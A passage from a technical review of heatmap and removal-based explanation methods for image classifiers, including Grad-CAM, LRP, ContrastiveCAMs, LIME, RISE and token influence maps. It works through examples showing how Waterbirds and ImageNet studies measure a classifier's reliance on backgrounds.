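Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. Suppose the inputs are evidence for a bird, with a value of 1, and evidence for water, with a value of 3, and that both are zero in the baseline. The output is 1, and integrated gradients attribute all of it to the bird, even though removing the water would reduce the output to zero. Another method, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the resulting changes,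 attributes half to each. Both attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the score of one class and passes it back through the network to the pixels. In the basic version, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit's value. If a logit of 6 is the sum of +8 from one unit and −2 from another, the units receive relevance of 8 and −2. If three quarters of the first unit's value came from the bird and one quarter from the water, the bird receives 6 of that unit's 8 points and the water receives 2. The −2 is passed back through the second unit in the same way, so the total relevance remains 6.

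When contributions nearly cancel, LRP would divide by a number close to zero. A common variant, ε-LRP, prevents this by adding a small number ε to the divisor. This loses some relevance, and the constants in each layer absorb more, so the pixel values sum only approximately to the score. Draelos and Carin cite a proof that ε-LRP is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by a modified gradient, which uses the ratio of output to input at each nonlinear step instead of the slope.

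Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, use the absolute value of the relevance in the background to indicate how strongly the background affects the output. This keeps the negative relevance that clipping would discard, so a background that lowers the score of the true class counts as much as one that raises it.

However, LRP depends on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that give the same output for every input, and LRP assigned different relevance to the inputs in each. Integrated gradients gave identical results for both because gradients depend only on the function from input to output. A difference between the LRP maps of two classifiers may therefore come from how the classifiers are built instead of how they respond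 to the background.

| Method | Value at each location | What the values sum to |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, before clipping | Features times their average gradients | The logit minus a constant, if the network ends in pooling and one linear layer |
| HiResCAM | Features times their own gradients | The logit minus a constant, if the network ends in one linear layer, with or without pooling |
| Integrated gradients | Difference from the baseline times the average gradient along the path | The output for the image minus the output for the baseline |
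| ε-LRP | Relevance passed back from the layer above | Approximately the class's score |

### Relevance maps for vision transformers

A transformer already computes attention weights, which set how much each token takes from the others. These weights can be displayed as a heatmap, but the same weights are used for every class, so they can't show which patches favoured "waterbird" over "landbird". They also leave out what information each token passed on and what later layers did with it. A water patch with a large weight could therefore be evidence for either class or have no effect on the prediction.

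Attention is also not the only route from input to output. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection about an older kind of language network, in which information also travels through memory cells. It applies to vision transformers too, because each layer adds attention's output to the token's existing features instead of replacing them.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, use maps that combine attention weights with gradients. The procedure multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, which makes the map specific to the class. It then sets negative products to zero, averages across the attention heads in each layer, and combines the layers to trace relevance back to the image patches. When one transformer labeled a bus "snowplow", they used these maps to attribute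 the label to the snow in the picture.

Their maps run from 0 to 1 and do not sum to the score. Like a clipped Grad-CAM map, they cannot show that a region counted against the class, so the snowplow map does not show whether the bus lowered the snowplow score. Multiplying pixels by plain gradients would keep the signs, but Chefer and colleagues cite work in which this gave unfaithful results for transformers.

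Setpal and Liu restrict their own method to convolutional networks because attention mixes the tokens.

### Different class maps with the same probabilities

Even a map that sums exactly to a logit may not explain the prediction, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Setpal and Liu extend this to maps by noting that adding the same map to the HiResCAM maps of all classes does not change the probabilities.

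The invented example below has one bird cell, three background cells and a separate logit for each class. The true label is "waterbird" and the background is land. Because these are HiResCAM values, each row sums to a logit instead of averaging to one.

| Map | Bird cell | Background cells | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Landbird | 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Waterbird, after adding (0, 3, 3, 3) | 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 13 |
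| Landbird, after adding (0, 3, 3, 3) | 0 | 5, 5, 4 | 14 |
| Waterbird minus landbird, before or after | 4 | −2, −2, −1 | −1 |

The waterbird probability is 27% in both cases, but the first waterbird map places everything on the bird, while the third row places 9 of its 13 points on the background. Even without clipping, neither shows that the background favours "landbird". Only the difference in the last row shows this, and the addition doesn't change that row.

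A given network has only one set of logits, so it gives one HiResCAM map per class for each image. But another network could give the same probabilities for every image and have different maps. Adding the same list of numbers to the output weights of every class creates such a network. For a single image, a suitable list can usually produce any desired shift in the maps, since a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights per class to adjust and only 49 cells to match.

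The theorem proves that such shifts are possible, but not that they are large in practice. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not push the network to shift all the maps together. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to shrink any shift already present. But if training rewards a particular HiResCAM map, the network can learn to produce it by shifting all the maps together. Setpal and Liu show examples from a ResNet-50 trained to keep its heatmap on the object. In them, the HiResCAM maps lay on the object, but the differences between the maps for different classes showed that the background was driving the prediction.

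Their solution, *ContrastiveCAMs*, subtracts the HiResCAM map of one class from that of another. In the example, this gives (4, −2, −2, −1) for "waterbird" against "landbird". If the output layer has no constants, the sums of these difference maps determine the probabilities exactly. Otherwise, the calculation must also include the differences between the classes' constants. A two-class network with a single output doesn't need the subtraction, because its one map already compares the classes.

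With 1,000 classes, each class has 999 difference maps, so Setpal and Liu also define a summary that subtracts the average map of all classes. Shifts don't affect this summary either, but it gives implausible classes as much weight as plausible ones. For a husky, "malamute" is only one of the thousand classes in the average, and a background cell that favours "husky" over some classes but "malamute" over "husky" may have a value near zero. Comparing the predicted class directly with the true one is better for explaining a particular error.

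A related method, DiffGradCAM, subtracts the average from Grad-CAM maps instead. Setpal and Liu consider it less closely tied to the prediction, but in a network with pooling and one linear layer, the two methods give the same map before any clipping.

### What a zero in the map implies about the pixels

Setpal and Liu also claim that if a cell is zero in all the difference maps, the corresponding image patch has no influence on the prediction. In their proof, they write the probability as a function of sums over cells and drop the terms that are zero. This shows that the cell adds nothing to any difference between logits, but the pixels beneath it may still influence the prediction because they also affect other cells.

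A small example refutes the stronger claim. Three patches in a row have brightness 1, 3 and 3. For each of the first two patches, a filter subtracts the patch's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour and sets negative results to zero, so the two cells contain 2 and 0. The waterbird logit is the sum of the cells and the landbird logit is zero, so the difference map is also (2, 0). Raising the brightness of the second patch from 3 to 5 changes the map to (4, 0) and increases the waterbird probability from 88% to 98%. The second patch affects the prediction through the first cell, even though its own cell stays at zero.

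The effect can be much larger in a ResNet-50, because its cells have receptive fields wider than the image. If the water beside a bird helps produce the features in the bird's cell, the map attributes that influence to the bird. The claim is more accurate for a BagNet because its patches are small, although overlapping patches still share pixels.

Even if each cell depended only on its own patch, a zero would apply only to the patch's current contents. Replacing an uninformative piece of sky with water could still change the label. ContrastiveCAMs identify exactly which cells of the final grid separate the classes, but finding out which pixels matter requires changing them.

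### Turning the numbers into a picture

The final grid is much coarser than the image. In a standard ResNet-50, each of the 49 cells corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square. Software usually enlarges the grid by *bilinear interpolation*, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. A pixel halfway between a bird cell of 4 and a background cell of 0 gets a value of 2, which the network never computed. The interpolation may therefore have produced a smooth patch of colour that seems to follow the bird's outline. Drawing the cells as plain squares looks cruder but shows the real resolution.

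Selvaraju and colleagues added fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by *guided backpropagation*, a pixel-level map based on modified gradients. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows details such as a cat's stripes. But Draelos and Carin cite evidence that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, and that Guided Grad-CAM looks convincing even when the network's weights are randomised, so sharp outlines in the map are not evidence that the classifier used them.

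Heatmap colours follow no fixed convention. In one figure, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for evidence in their Grad-CAM maps and blue for evidence in the removal maps beside them. Sundararajan and colleagues mark positive values green and negative values red on a scan of a retina, but use red for positive values in text. A map with positive and negative values needs a scale with a neutral colour at zero. If software rescales the difference map (4, −2, −2, −1) to the range 0 to 1, the last cell becomes 0.17 and looks like weak evidence for "waterbird", although it is evidence against it.

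Dividing each image's map by its own maximum also hides how strong the evidence is. The maps (4, 2, 2, 1) and (0.04, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01) become identical, even though the evidence in the first could change a prediction and the evidence in the second would hardly affect it.

In an adversarial attack, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 40% to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to the attack, but it also means that a clear map of the dog doesn't show that "boxer" was a likely label. Printing the class's probability and the map's largest and smallest values beside the picture would prevent that mistake. When the same bird appears on two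 backgrounds, both maps also need the same colour scale, or a change in the strength of the background evidence may not be visible.

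## Removing regions and recording how the prediction changes

Making a removal map only requires running the classifier again on altered images, without access to the network's features or gradients. The map also captures influence that a map of the final grid can assign to the wrong place, such as the effect of water on the features in the bird's cell. But something must fill the hidden area, and the map depends on that filler and on how much of the image is hidden at a time.

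### A sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the procedure as a formula. Let x be the image, f a filler image (here plain grey) and m a mask that is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. The altered image is

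x̄ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + f ⊙ m

where ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. If s is the probability of the chosen class and x̄ᵢ is the image with the square centred at position i, the map's value there is

Aᵢ = s(x) − s(x̄ᵢ)

A positive value means that hiding the area lowered the probability, and a negative value means that hiding it raised the probability, so the area had counted against the class. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a square 29 pixels wide in steps of 3 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, this gives a 66 by 66 map and takes 4,356 runs of the classifier. The width of the square is arbitrary, but maps of the same image differed across the five widths they tried, from 5 to 53 pixels.

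Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable class at each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, this class was "Pomeranian" at most positions but "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. This map therefore shows "tennis ball" over the face, whereas a map of local predictions would ideally show it over the ball.

Such a map is useful for explaining errors. Suppose a classifier labels a waterbird in a forest "landbird", and covering one group of trees changes the label to "waterbird". The error then depended on those trees, at least with this filler. A map of the "landbird" probability would show that it drops there, but not whether it drops enough to change the label.

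### Random masks: RISE and LIME

A small square hides only one area at a time. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, hides many areas at once. It generates N random masks by enlarging small grids of zeros and ones, multiplies the image by each mask, and records the class probability. If Mᵢⱼ is the value of mask i at pixel j (1 for visible, 0 for hidden) and p is the average mask value, the map's value at pixel j is

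Rⱼ = (1 / (N · p)) × Σᵢ s(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢⱼ

The heatmap's value at pixel j is approximately the average probability over the masks that left that pixel visible. A pixel with no influence gets the overall average instead of zero, so only differences within the map are informative.

LIME comes from Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), who also built the wolf and husky classifier described earlier. It first divides the image into *superpixels*, irregular patches of similar colour, then greys out random sets of them and fits a simple linear model to the resulting probabilities. Let vᵢₖ be 1 if superpixel k is visible in sample i, and 0 otherwise. LIME chooses the numbers a₀ and aₖ that minimise

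Σᵢ wᵢ · (s(x̄ᵢ) − a₀ − Σₖ aₖ vᵢₖ)² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|

The weight wᵢ is larger for samples closer to the original image, and the last term pushes small values of aₖ to zero. LIME then colours each superpixel by its aₖ, which estimates how much the probability rises when that superpixel is visible.

By default, LIME uses 50 superpixels and samples 1,000 of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible combinations. Agarwal and Nguyen found that drawing a different random set of samples could change the map.

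### Missingness bias

With these methods, the output can change not only because information is missing, as they assume, but also because the filler resembles something the classifier has learned to recognise. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, call this *missingness bias*, following Jain and colleagues (2022).

Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, using 500 partly greyed copies of each photograph. A ResNet-50 assigned about 20.5% of these copies to three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the labels were spread evenly, three classes would receive 0.3%. The photographs showed many different things, so the grey patches were the main thing the copies had in common. When a program filled the same gaps with realistic content, the labels were spread almost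 evenly over the classes.

This bias can make harmless background look important. In a photograph of a freight car, a grey square over part of the car lowered the class probability from 83% to 39%. Greying out parts of the background instead, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.3%. The grey patches themselves may have caused the larger drop, so it doesn't show that the classifier depended on the scenery more than on the car. Something similar probably happened with Karjauv's garden spider, where a plain mask changed the labels of nearby web cells.

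Fillers can also leave evidence of the removed object behind. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs along its outline and filled the hole in four ways. Another network, Inception-v3, had labelled 92.3% of the originals correctly. It still labelled 26.4% correctly when the hole was filled with a blurred version of the bird, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with a realistic fill and 4.4% with random noise. A grey hole still shows the bird's outline. Blurring removes even less evidence. When they blurred entire images, the average probability of the correct class was still 32%.

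These figures are not enough to rank the fillers, because a low accuracy has two possible causes. Noise may have removed the most evidence, or it may have pushed the classifier towards some unrelated class. Even a perfect filler might not bring accuracy down to chance, because the classifier may identify some of the birds from the background.

### Filling the gap realistically, or leaving it out

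Agarwal and Nguyen filled the sliding square realistically using an *inpainter*, a network trained to complete pictures with missing parts. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a 53-pixel grey square placed outside the object's box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average. With inpainting, the average change fell to 0.04.

Part of that reduction probably reflects less missingness bias, but the inpainter may also contribute by filling the region with content similar to what was removed. If the square covers some of the water in a lake, the inpainter will paint more water. The test then measures whether that patch of water mattered, given the rest of the lake, and gives little information about whether the classifier relies on water. A small change after inpainting is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the background.

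Inpainting the whole background is even harder. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in 50 photographs and used the inpainter to fill in the rest, it put feathers and beaks into the scenery, because it had learned to fill gaps from the background around them and no background was left. Pasting in a real scene, as in the Waterbirds tests described earlier, avoids this problem.

Another remedy is to train the classifier on the filler. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask generator and a classifier together. The filler is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image, and the classifier learns from both masked and complete images. This makes the noise part of the classifier's training data, but the maps describe the new classifier and can't diagnose an existing one. Since the two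 networks learn together, the generator might also learn to encode the class in the shape of the mask.

Vision transformers allow a more direct solution, because they accept any number of tokens. Instead of covering a patch, one can delete its token from the input. A convolutional network requires a complete grid of pixels, so this is impossible there. Kang and colleagues use a transformer that divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 tokens. If ŷ is the probability of the correct class for the full image, and ŷ₋ₖ is the probability without token k, the influence of token k is

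Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

The *token influence map* is the list of all 196 values. Kang and colleagues then compare the values inside and outside the object's box, using scores covered in the next section.

They argue that the shortened input stays within the network's natural input space, so any change in the prediction must come from the missing information. That is plausible when one token in 196 is missing, but less certain when someone deletes half the image, as Vilas and colleagues did by removing all of an object's tokens, because a network trained only on complete images has never had to classify so few tokens.

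### When the object or the background alone is enough

Deleting one token at a time has a different weakness because it understates evidence that several tokens share, as in the earlier example with two water cells. The same problem occurs with whole regions. Suppose the probability of "waterbird" is 1 when either the bird or the water is visible, and 0 when both are hidden. Hiding only one of them leaves the probability at 1, so the removal map is blank even though these two regions are the only evidence in the picture.

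The *Shapley value*, the alternative to integrated gradients mentioned in the previous section, avoids the blank map. It is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and it averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. The bird raises the probability from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½, as is the water's.

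| What the classifier needs | Bird alone | Water alone | Both | Change when bird is hidden | Change when water is hidden | Shapley values (bird, water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Only the bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |

Shapley values do not distinguish the first row from the second, although the two classifiers would behave differently on a new background. If plain grey replaced the water, the first classifier would still recognise the bird and the second would not. Random masks don't distinguish the rows either. If each region is visible half the time, the average probability in both rows is ½ higher when the bird is visible than when it's hidden. LIME's fitted values would also be ½ and ½ in both rows if all samples had equal weight and the fit had no penalty.

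Kang and colleagues relate their map to the Shapley value φₖ of a token:

φₖ = Δₖ / 196 + terms for interactions between tokens

The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other tokens already present, from 0 to 195. The token influence map covers only the case where all 195 others are present. In the first row of the table, that is the case in which the change is zero.

Computing exact Shapley values for 196 tokens would require running the classifier on 2¹⁹⁶ combinations, so researchers estimate them from samples. Most of those samples lack much of the image, so the classifier again receives unfamiliar inputs, which can cause missingness bias. Hiding less of the image at a time reduces this bias but misses evidence that several regions share, and no mask size avoids both problems.

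### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is *necessary* if the classifier's label changes when that region is hidden. It is *sufficient* if the label stays the same when everything else is hidden. The bird is sufficient but not necessary in the first row of the table, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. The maps described so far mostly test for necessity, so a region with a low value may still be sufficient.

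Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched directly for sufficient pixels. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the average value over all images, f_c is the probability of the predicted class c, and τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.99. The search starts from the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least. For the larger ImageNet images, the search uses gradients to choose many pixels to mask at each step.

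On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the average sufficient subset was under 5% of the image at the 0.99 threshold. A ResNet18 labelled 95.2% of full test images correctly and 94.8% of images reduced to their best 5% of pixels. With a random 5%, it did no better than guessing. Carter and colleagues showed the reduced images to four people, who labelled only 19.2% correctly. The researchers call a classifier's confidence without recognisable evidence *overinterpretation*.

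On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and many were near the image borders. For a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the plate's rim and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their inference that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. An image can have several sufficient subsets, and the search finds only some of them, so the panda itself may also have been sufficient. The search method also affects where the pixels lie. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version found subsets concentrated at the edges, but the original version did not. Carter and colleagues are right to treat both as valid if the question is whether those pixels suffice with this filler, but this doesn't show that the network depends on them when the full image is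 available.

The values used to fill masked pixels are also a concern, because an image with 95% of its pixels masked looks nothing like a photograph. Networks trained and tested with a random fifth of the pixels set to zero had larger sufficient subsets of pixels, possibly because they had learned to use more of each image or because the masked images differed less from their training images.

To show that the subsets contain real patterns from the dataset, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the subsets alone. A ResNet18 trained on 5% of each image reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. However, those pixels were selected to support the original network's predictions, which were usually correct, so their positions alone could have revealed the label. The comparison with random pixels does not rule this out, because random positions carry no information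 about the label. Another ResNet18, trained on full images, labelled only 25.8% of the reduced images correctly, so the subsets were at least partly specific to the network used to select them.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for a small region that preserves the output, using a soft mask instead of removing pixels one by one. They fill the rest with a mixture of a heavily distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same image. Blurring can leave much of an image's information intact, so some of the evidence may still come from the filler. They claim only that the region is sufficient in images composed this way. They also found that different network designs often had different sufficient regions for the same image.

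### Birds without backgrounds

To find out whether a classifier relies on the object or the background, one can test each region as a whole, without searching for pixels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this with Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of the dataset and tested them on full images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in each test. Without backgrounds, the only groups are the two types of bird.

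| Training images | Full test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds match their background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background classified the isolated birds almost as well as one trained only on isolated birds. The bird alone was therefore enough for a correct prediction in most images, and the errors on full images arose because the background outweighed it. A test that only hid the bird could not have shown this.

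The network in the last row was trained on Waterbirds images without backgrounds, so it could not have learned the correlation there, yet its accuracy also fell, to 75.2%, when backgrounds were present. The unfamiliar scenery may have caused the drop, or the network's earlier training on ImageNet may have contributed. A fall in accuracy when backgrounds are added therefore does not prove that a classifier learned a spurious correlation. In the second and third rows, the correlation is the better explanation, because the backgrounds were familiar from training and accuracy fell more where the correlation was stronger.

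Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the networks had to name the scene and the bird was the misleading cue. With a 95% correlation between bird and scene, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on full images and 93.1% on scenes without birds. The birds misled the networks about as much as backgrounds had in the original task, so networks evidently do not always rely more on backgrounds than on objects.

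### Adding the two sets of logits

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared the logits for the three kinds of image and found that, approximately,

z(full image) ≈ z(bird only) + z

They call this *logit additivity* and suggest that the network processes the bird and the background nearly independently, then adds the results in its last layer.

Global average pooling makes such a result plausible. If each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it, the two logits on the right would add up to the full image's logit plus one extra term, the logit of an image with scenery where the bird had been and grey everywhere else. The sum would be close to the full image's logit whenever this extra term was close to zero. Real cells also depend on surrounding pixels, so the approximation had to be checked by experiment, and it may not hold for other datasets or networks.

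When regions contribute additively to the logit, a removal map of logits shows redundant evidence that a map of probabilities barely shows. Suppose a network has one output, positive for "waterbird", and the bird and the water each contribute +4 to the logit. The full image has a logit of 8 and a waterbird probability of 99.97%. Hiding either region leaves a logit of 4 and a probability of 98.2%. The probability map would be nearly blank, since each region changes the probability by less than two percentage points. The logit map would assign 4 to each region, which is also its Shapley value. Recording logits as well as probabilities takes no extra computation, but it doesn't help if the network combines the regions non-additively.

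### Backgrounds without birds

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, tested object-only and background-only inputs on 1,000 Waterbirds images. Their classifier cuts each image into segments and adds up weighted scores for them. For the object-only input, they kept the pixels in any segment the classifier uses and filled the rest with the image's average colour. For the background-only input, they did the reverse. The object region therefore depends on automatic segmentation and may not match the bird's exact outline. They number the four groups without naming them, but the results make it fairly clear in which two the scene matches the bird.

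| Input | Average | Matching scene (two groups) | Mismatched scene (two groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 84.7% | 97.6%, 98.2% | 70.5%, 77.0% |
| Object only | 84.1% | 88.7%, 89.3% | 78.1%, 84.1% |
| Background only | 61.3% | 90.6%, 97.3% | 30.3%, 34.5% |

The background raised accuracy by about 9 points where the scene matched the bird and lowered it by 7 to 8 points where it didn't. These effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy was almost the same with and without the background.

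Random guessing between the two classes would give 50% accuracy. With only the background visible, the classifier averaged 61.3%, which is not far above chance. On the worst group its accuracy was 30.3%, so it usually mislabeled those images from the background alone.

The same row also suggests that some information about the bird survived the removal, perhaps in the outline of the filled area or in parts of the bird that the segments missed. The label followed the scene in at least 90.6% of images in the matching groups, but in at most 69.7% in the mismatched groups. If nothing of the bird had remained, these rates should have been similar, because both sets of groups contain the same two kinds of scene. With a cleaner removal, the worst group's accuracy might well have been lower than 30.3%.

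## Measuring how much of a heatmap falls on the object and on the background

Accuracy on birds without backgrounds, or on backgrounds without birds, is measured over a whole set of images. For a single prediction, researchers lay an object mask over the heatmap and compare the values inside the mask with those outside. There are several ways to compare them, and they can give opposite impressions of the same heatmap.

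### Fitting the mask to the grid

A mask marks pixels, but many heatmaps have only 49 or 196 cells. One can enlarge the heatmap and apply the mask to its pixels, or reduce the mask to the size of the grid. Setpal and Liu reduce the mask, giving each cell a 1 if its patch belongs to the object and a 0 if it belongs to the background. Kang and colleagues similarly sort their transformers' 196 tokens into object and background, mostly using ImageNet's bounding boxes.

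Cells on the object's edge contain both object and background. Under Karjauv's rule, any cell touching a box is an object cell, so an object 40 pixels square has between 4 and 9 cells of 32 pixels, depending on its position. Those cells cover 2.6 to 5.8 times the object's area. A stricter rule might require the object to fill more than half of a cell. An object 20 pixels square would then have no cells, and the whole map would count as background.

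### Several measures applied to one map

The waterbird on land from the earlier sections has a difference map (waterbird minus landbird) of +4 on the bird and −2, −2 and −1 on the background. The *background share* is the fraction of the map's total absolute value that lies outside the mask. If cᵢ is the map's value at cell i,

R = (sum of |cᵢ| over background cells) / (sum of |cᵢ| over all cells)

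For this map, R = 5/9, or 56%. Setpal and Liu compute R from the true class's map minus the average map of all classes. With two classes, the result is half the difference map, and halving a map doesn't change its background share.

*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the heatmap's values over each region, then rescales the two averages to add up to 100%. It uses Grad-CAM maps, which usually have no negative values. With the signed values here, the procedure would give the bird 171% and the background −71%, so we average the absolute values. These averages are 4 for the bird and 1.67 for the background, which gives the bird 71%.

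The background share therefore suggests that the prediction depended mostly on the background, while the averages suggest that it depended mostly on the bird. They differ because the background covers three cells and the bird covers one. If every cell had the same absolute value, the averages would give 50% each regardless of area, but the background share would equal the background's share of the area. In Hard-ImageNet, a set of images chosen for their influential backgrounds, the objects cover only 13.96% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have a background share of about 86%. Setpal and Liu measured a lower share there, 68.5%, for an ordinary ResNet-50.

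Both measures are valid. In a network with global average pooling, the label depends on sums over cells, so the background share better describes how much of the evidence lay in the background. The averages show whether a typical part of the object counted for more than a typical part of the scene. The object can have the higher average even when the scene determines the label, as it does here.

Kang and colleagues define two *token spuriosity indices* for the removal maps that they make by deleting one token at a time:

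A-TSI = (average influence of tokens outside the box) / (average influence of tokens inside it)

M-TSI = (highest influence outside the box) / (highest influence inside it)

They interpret a value between 0 and 1 as greater reliance on the object than on the background, a value of 1 as equal reliance on both, and a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation.

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) uses a *pixel ratio*, which divides the positive values on the object by a total for the whole image. The paper describes this total in one place as the sum of all absolute values and in another as the sum of only the positive values. The table applies every measure to the waterbird on land and to the same bird on water, where the background values are +2, +2 and +1.

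| Measure | Bird on land (+4; −2, −2, −1) | Bird on water (+4; +2, +2, +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Background share | 56% | 56% |
| Object's percentage, from average absolute values | 71% | 71% |
| A-TSI | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| M-TSI | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pixel ratio, divided by absolute values | 44% | 44% |
| Pixel ratio, divided by positive values | 100% | 44% |

The share of the heatmap that falls on the background is the same on land, where the background causes the wrong label, as on water, where it helps. This share therefore can't distinguish a harmful background from a helpful one.

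The token spuriosity indices keep the sign, but they give the image with the harmful background the lower score, which is the wrong order for finding errors. Deleting that background would raise the probability of the true class, so its influence is negative. Kang and colleagues don't explain how to interpret negative scores. A ratio of two signed numbers is also ambiguous, because it is positive whether object and background both support the true class or both count against it.

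A simple addition is to report the signed sum for each region, as Setpal and Liu do when they split each logit into an object part and a background part before introducing R. The sums are +4 for the bird and −5 for the background on land, and +4 and +5 on water, so readers can immediately see when the background outweighs the bird. The sums can't fully replace the background share, because a background with one cell at +10 and another at −10 has a sum of zero despite its large effects.

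### Describing the background to CLIP

An and colleagues had CLIP choose between captions such as "a photo of a waterbird", and tested whether mentioning the background in the captions of both classes would make it rely more on the bird. They outlined the birds with Segment Anything, a program that separates objects from their surroundings, and made Grad-CAM maps for the probability of the correct class.

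On the Waterbirds test images, the bird's percentage averaged 62.8% with the plain captions. It rose to 66.3% when the captions included the correct background ("on land" or "on water"). With the wrong background it was 62.6%, and with random characters of the same length it was 62.3%, so the increase did not come from longer captions alone.

The change looks modest when converted to background shares. If a bird covers 15% of the picture, a figure of 62.8% means that 77% of the map's total value lies on the background, and a figure of 66.3% means that 74% does.

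### Three transformers on ImageNet

Kang and colleagues computed their indices for three transformers that share the ViT-B/16 design but were trained differently. One learned from labelled images. The other two learned features without labels, DINO by training one network to match another and MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

They left out 11,221 validation images whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. All three classifiers labelled 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and each of the other 12,458 was mislabelled by at least one. The table gives the average scores in the order supervised / DINO / MAE.

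| Tokens in the box | M-TSI, all three correct | A-TSI, all three correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 0.64 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.33 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.44 / 0.49 |
| 1–40 | 0.88 / 0.64 / 0.86 | 0.37 / 0.26 / 0.41 | 1.63 / 1.47 / 1.38 | 0.51 / 0.47 / 0.46 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 / 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.30 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.50 |
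| 81–120 | 0.62 / 0.30 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.34 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.51 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 / 0.24 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.41 / 0.52 |

On the images that all three networks classified correctly, DINO had the lowest scores for every object size. The networks had the same design and test images, so the difference must come from how they were trained. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO's matching procedure passes on mainly robust features, but this remains a guess because there was only one network per training method.

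The supervised network's M-TSI varied widely between images, with an average of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.76.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that correctly classified images generally have lower scores in all size groups. This is true of DINO, but for boxes of more than 80 tokens, the supervised network and MAE had higher scores on the correctly classified images by both indices. The comparison is also less clear because an image counts as misclassified if even one of the three networks got it wrong.

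### Object size and the maximum

M-TSI was highest for small objects. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that it detects spurious correlations more effectively when the object is small, but some of the increase probably comes from the formula. The numerator and denominator are both maximums, and a maximum tends to be higher when it is taken over more values. As the object shrinks, the numerator covers more values and the denominator covers fewer, which tends to raise M-TSI.

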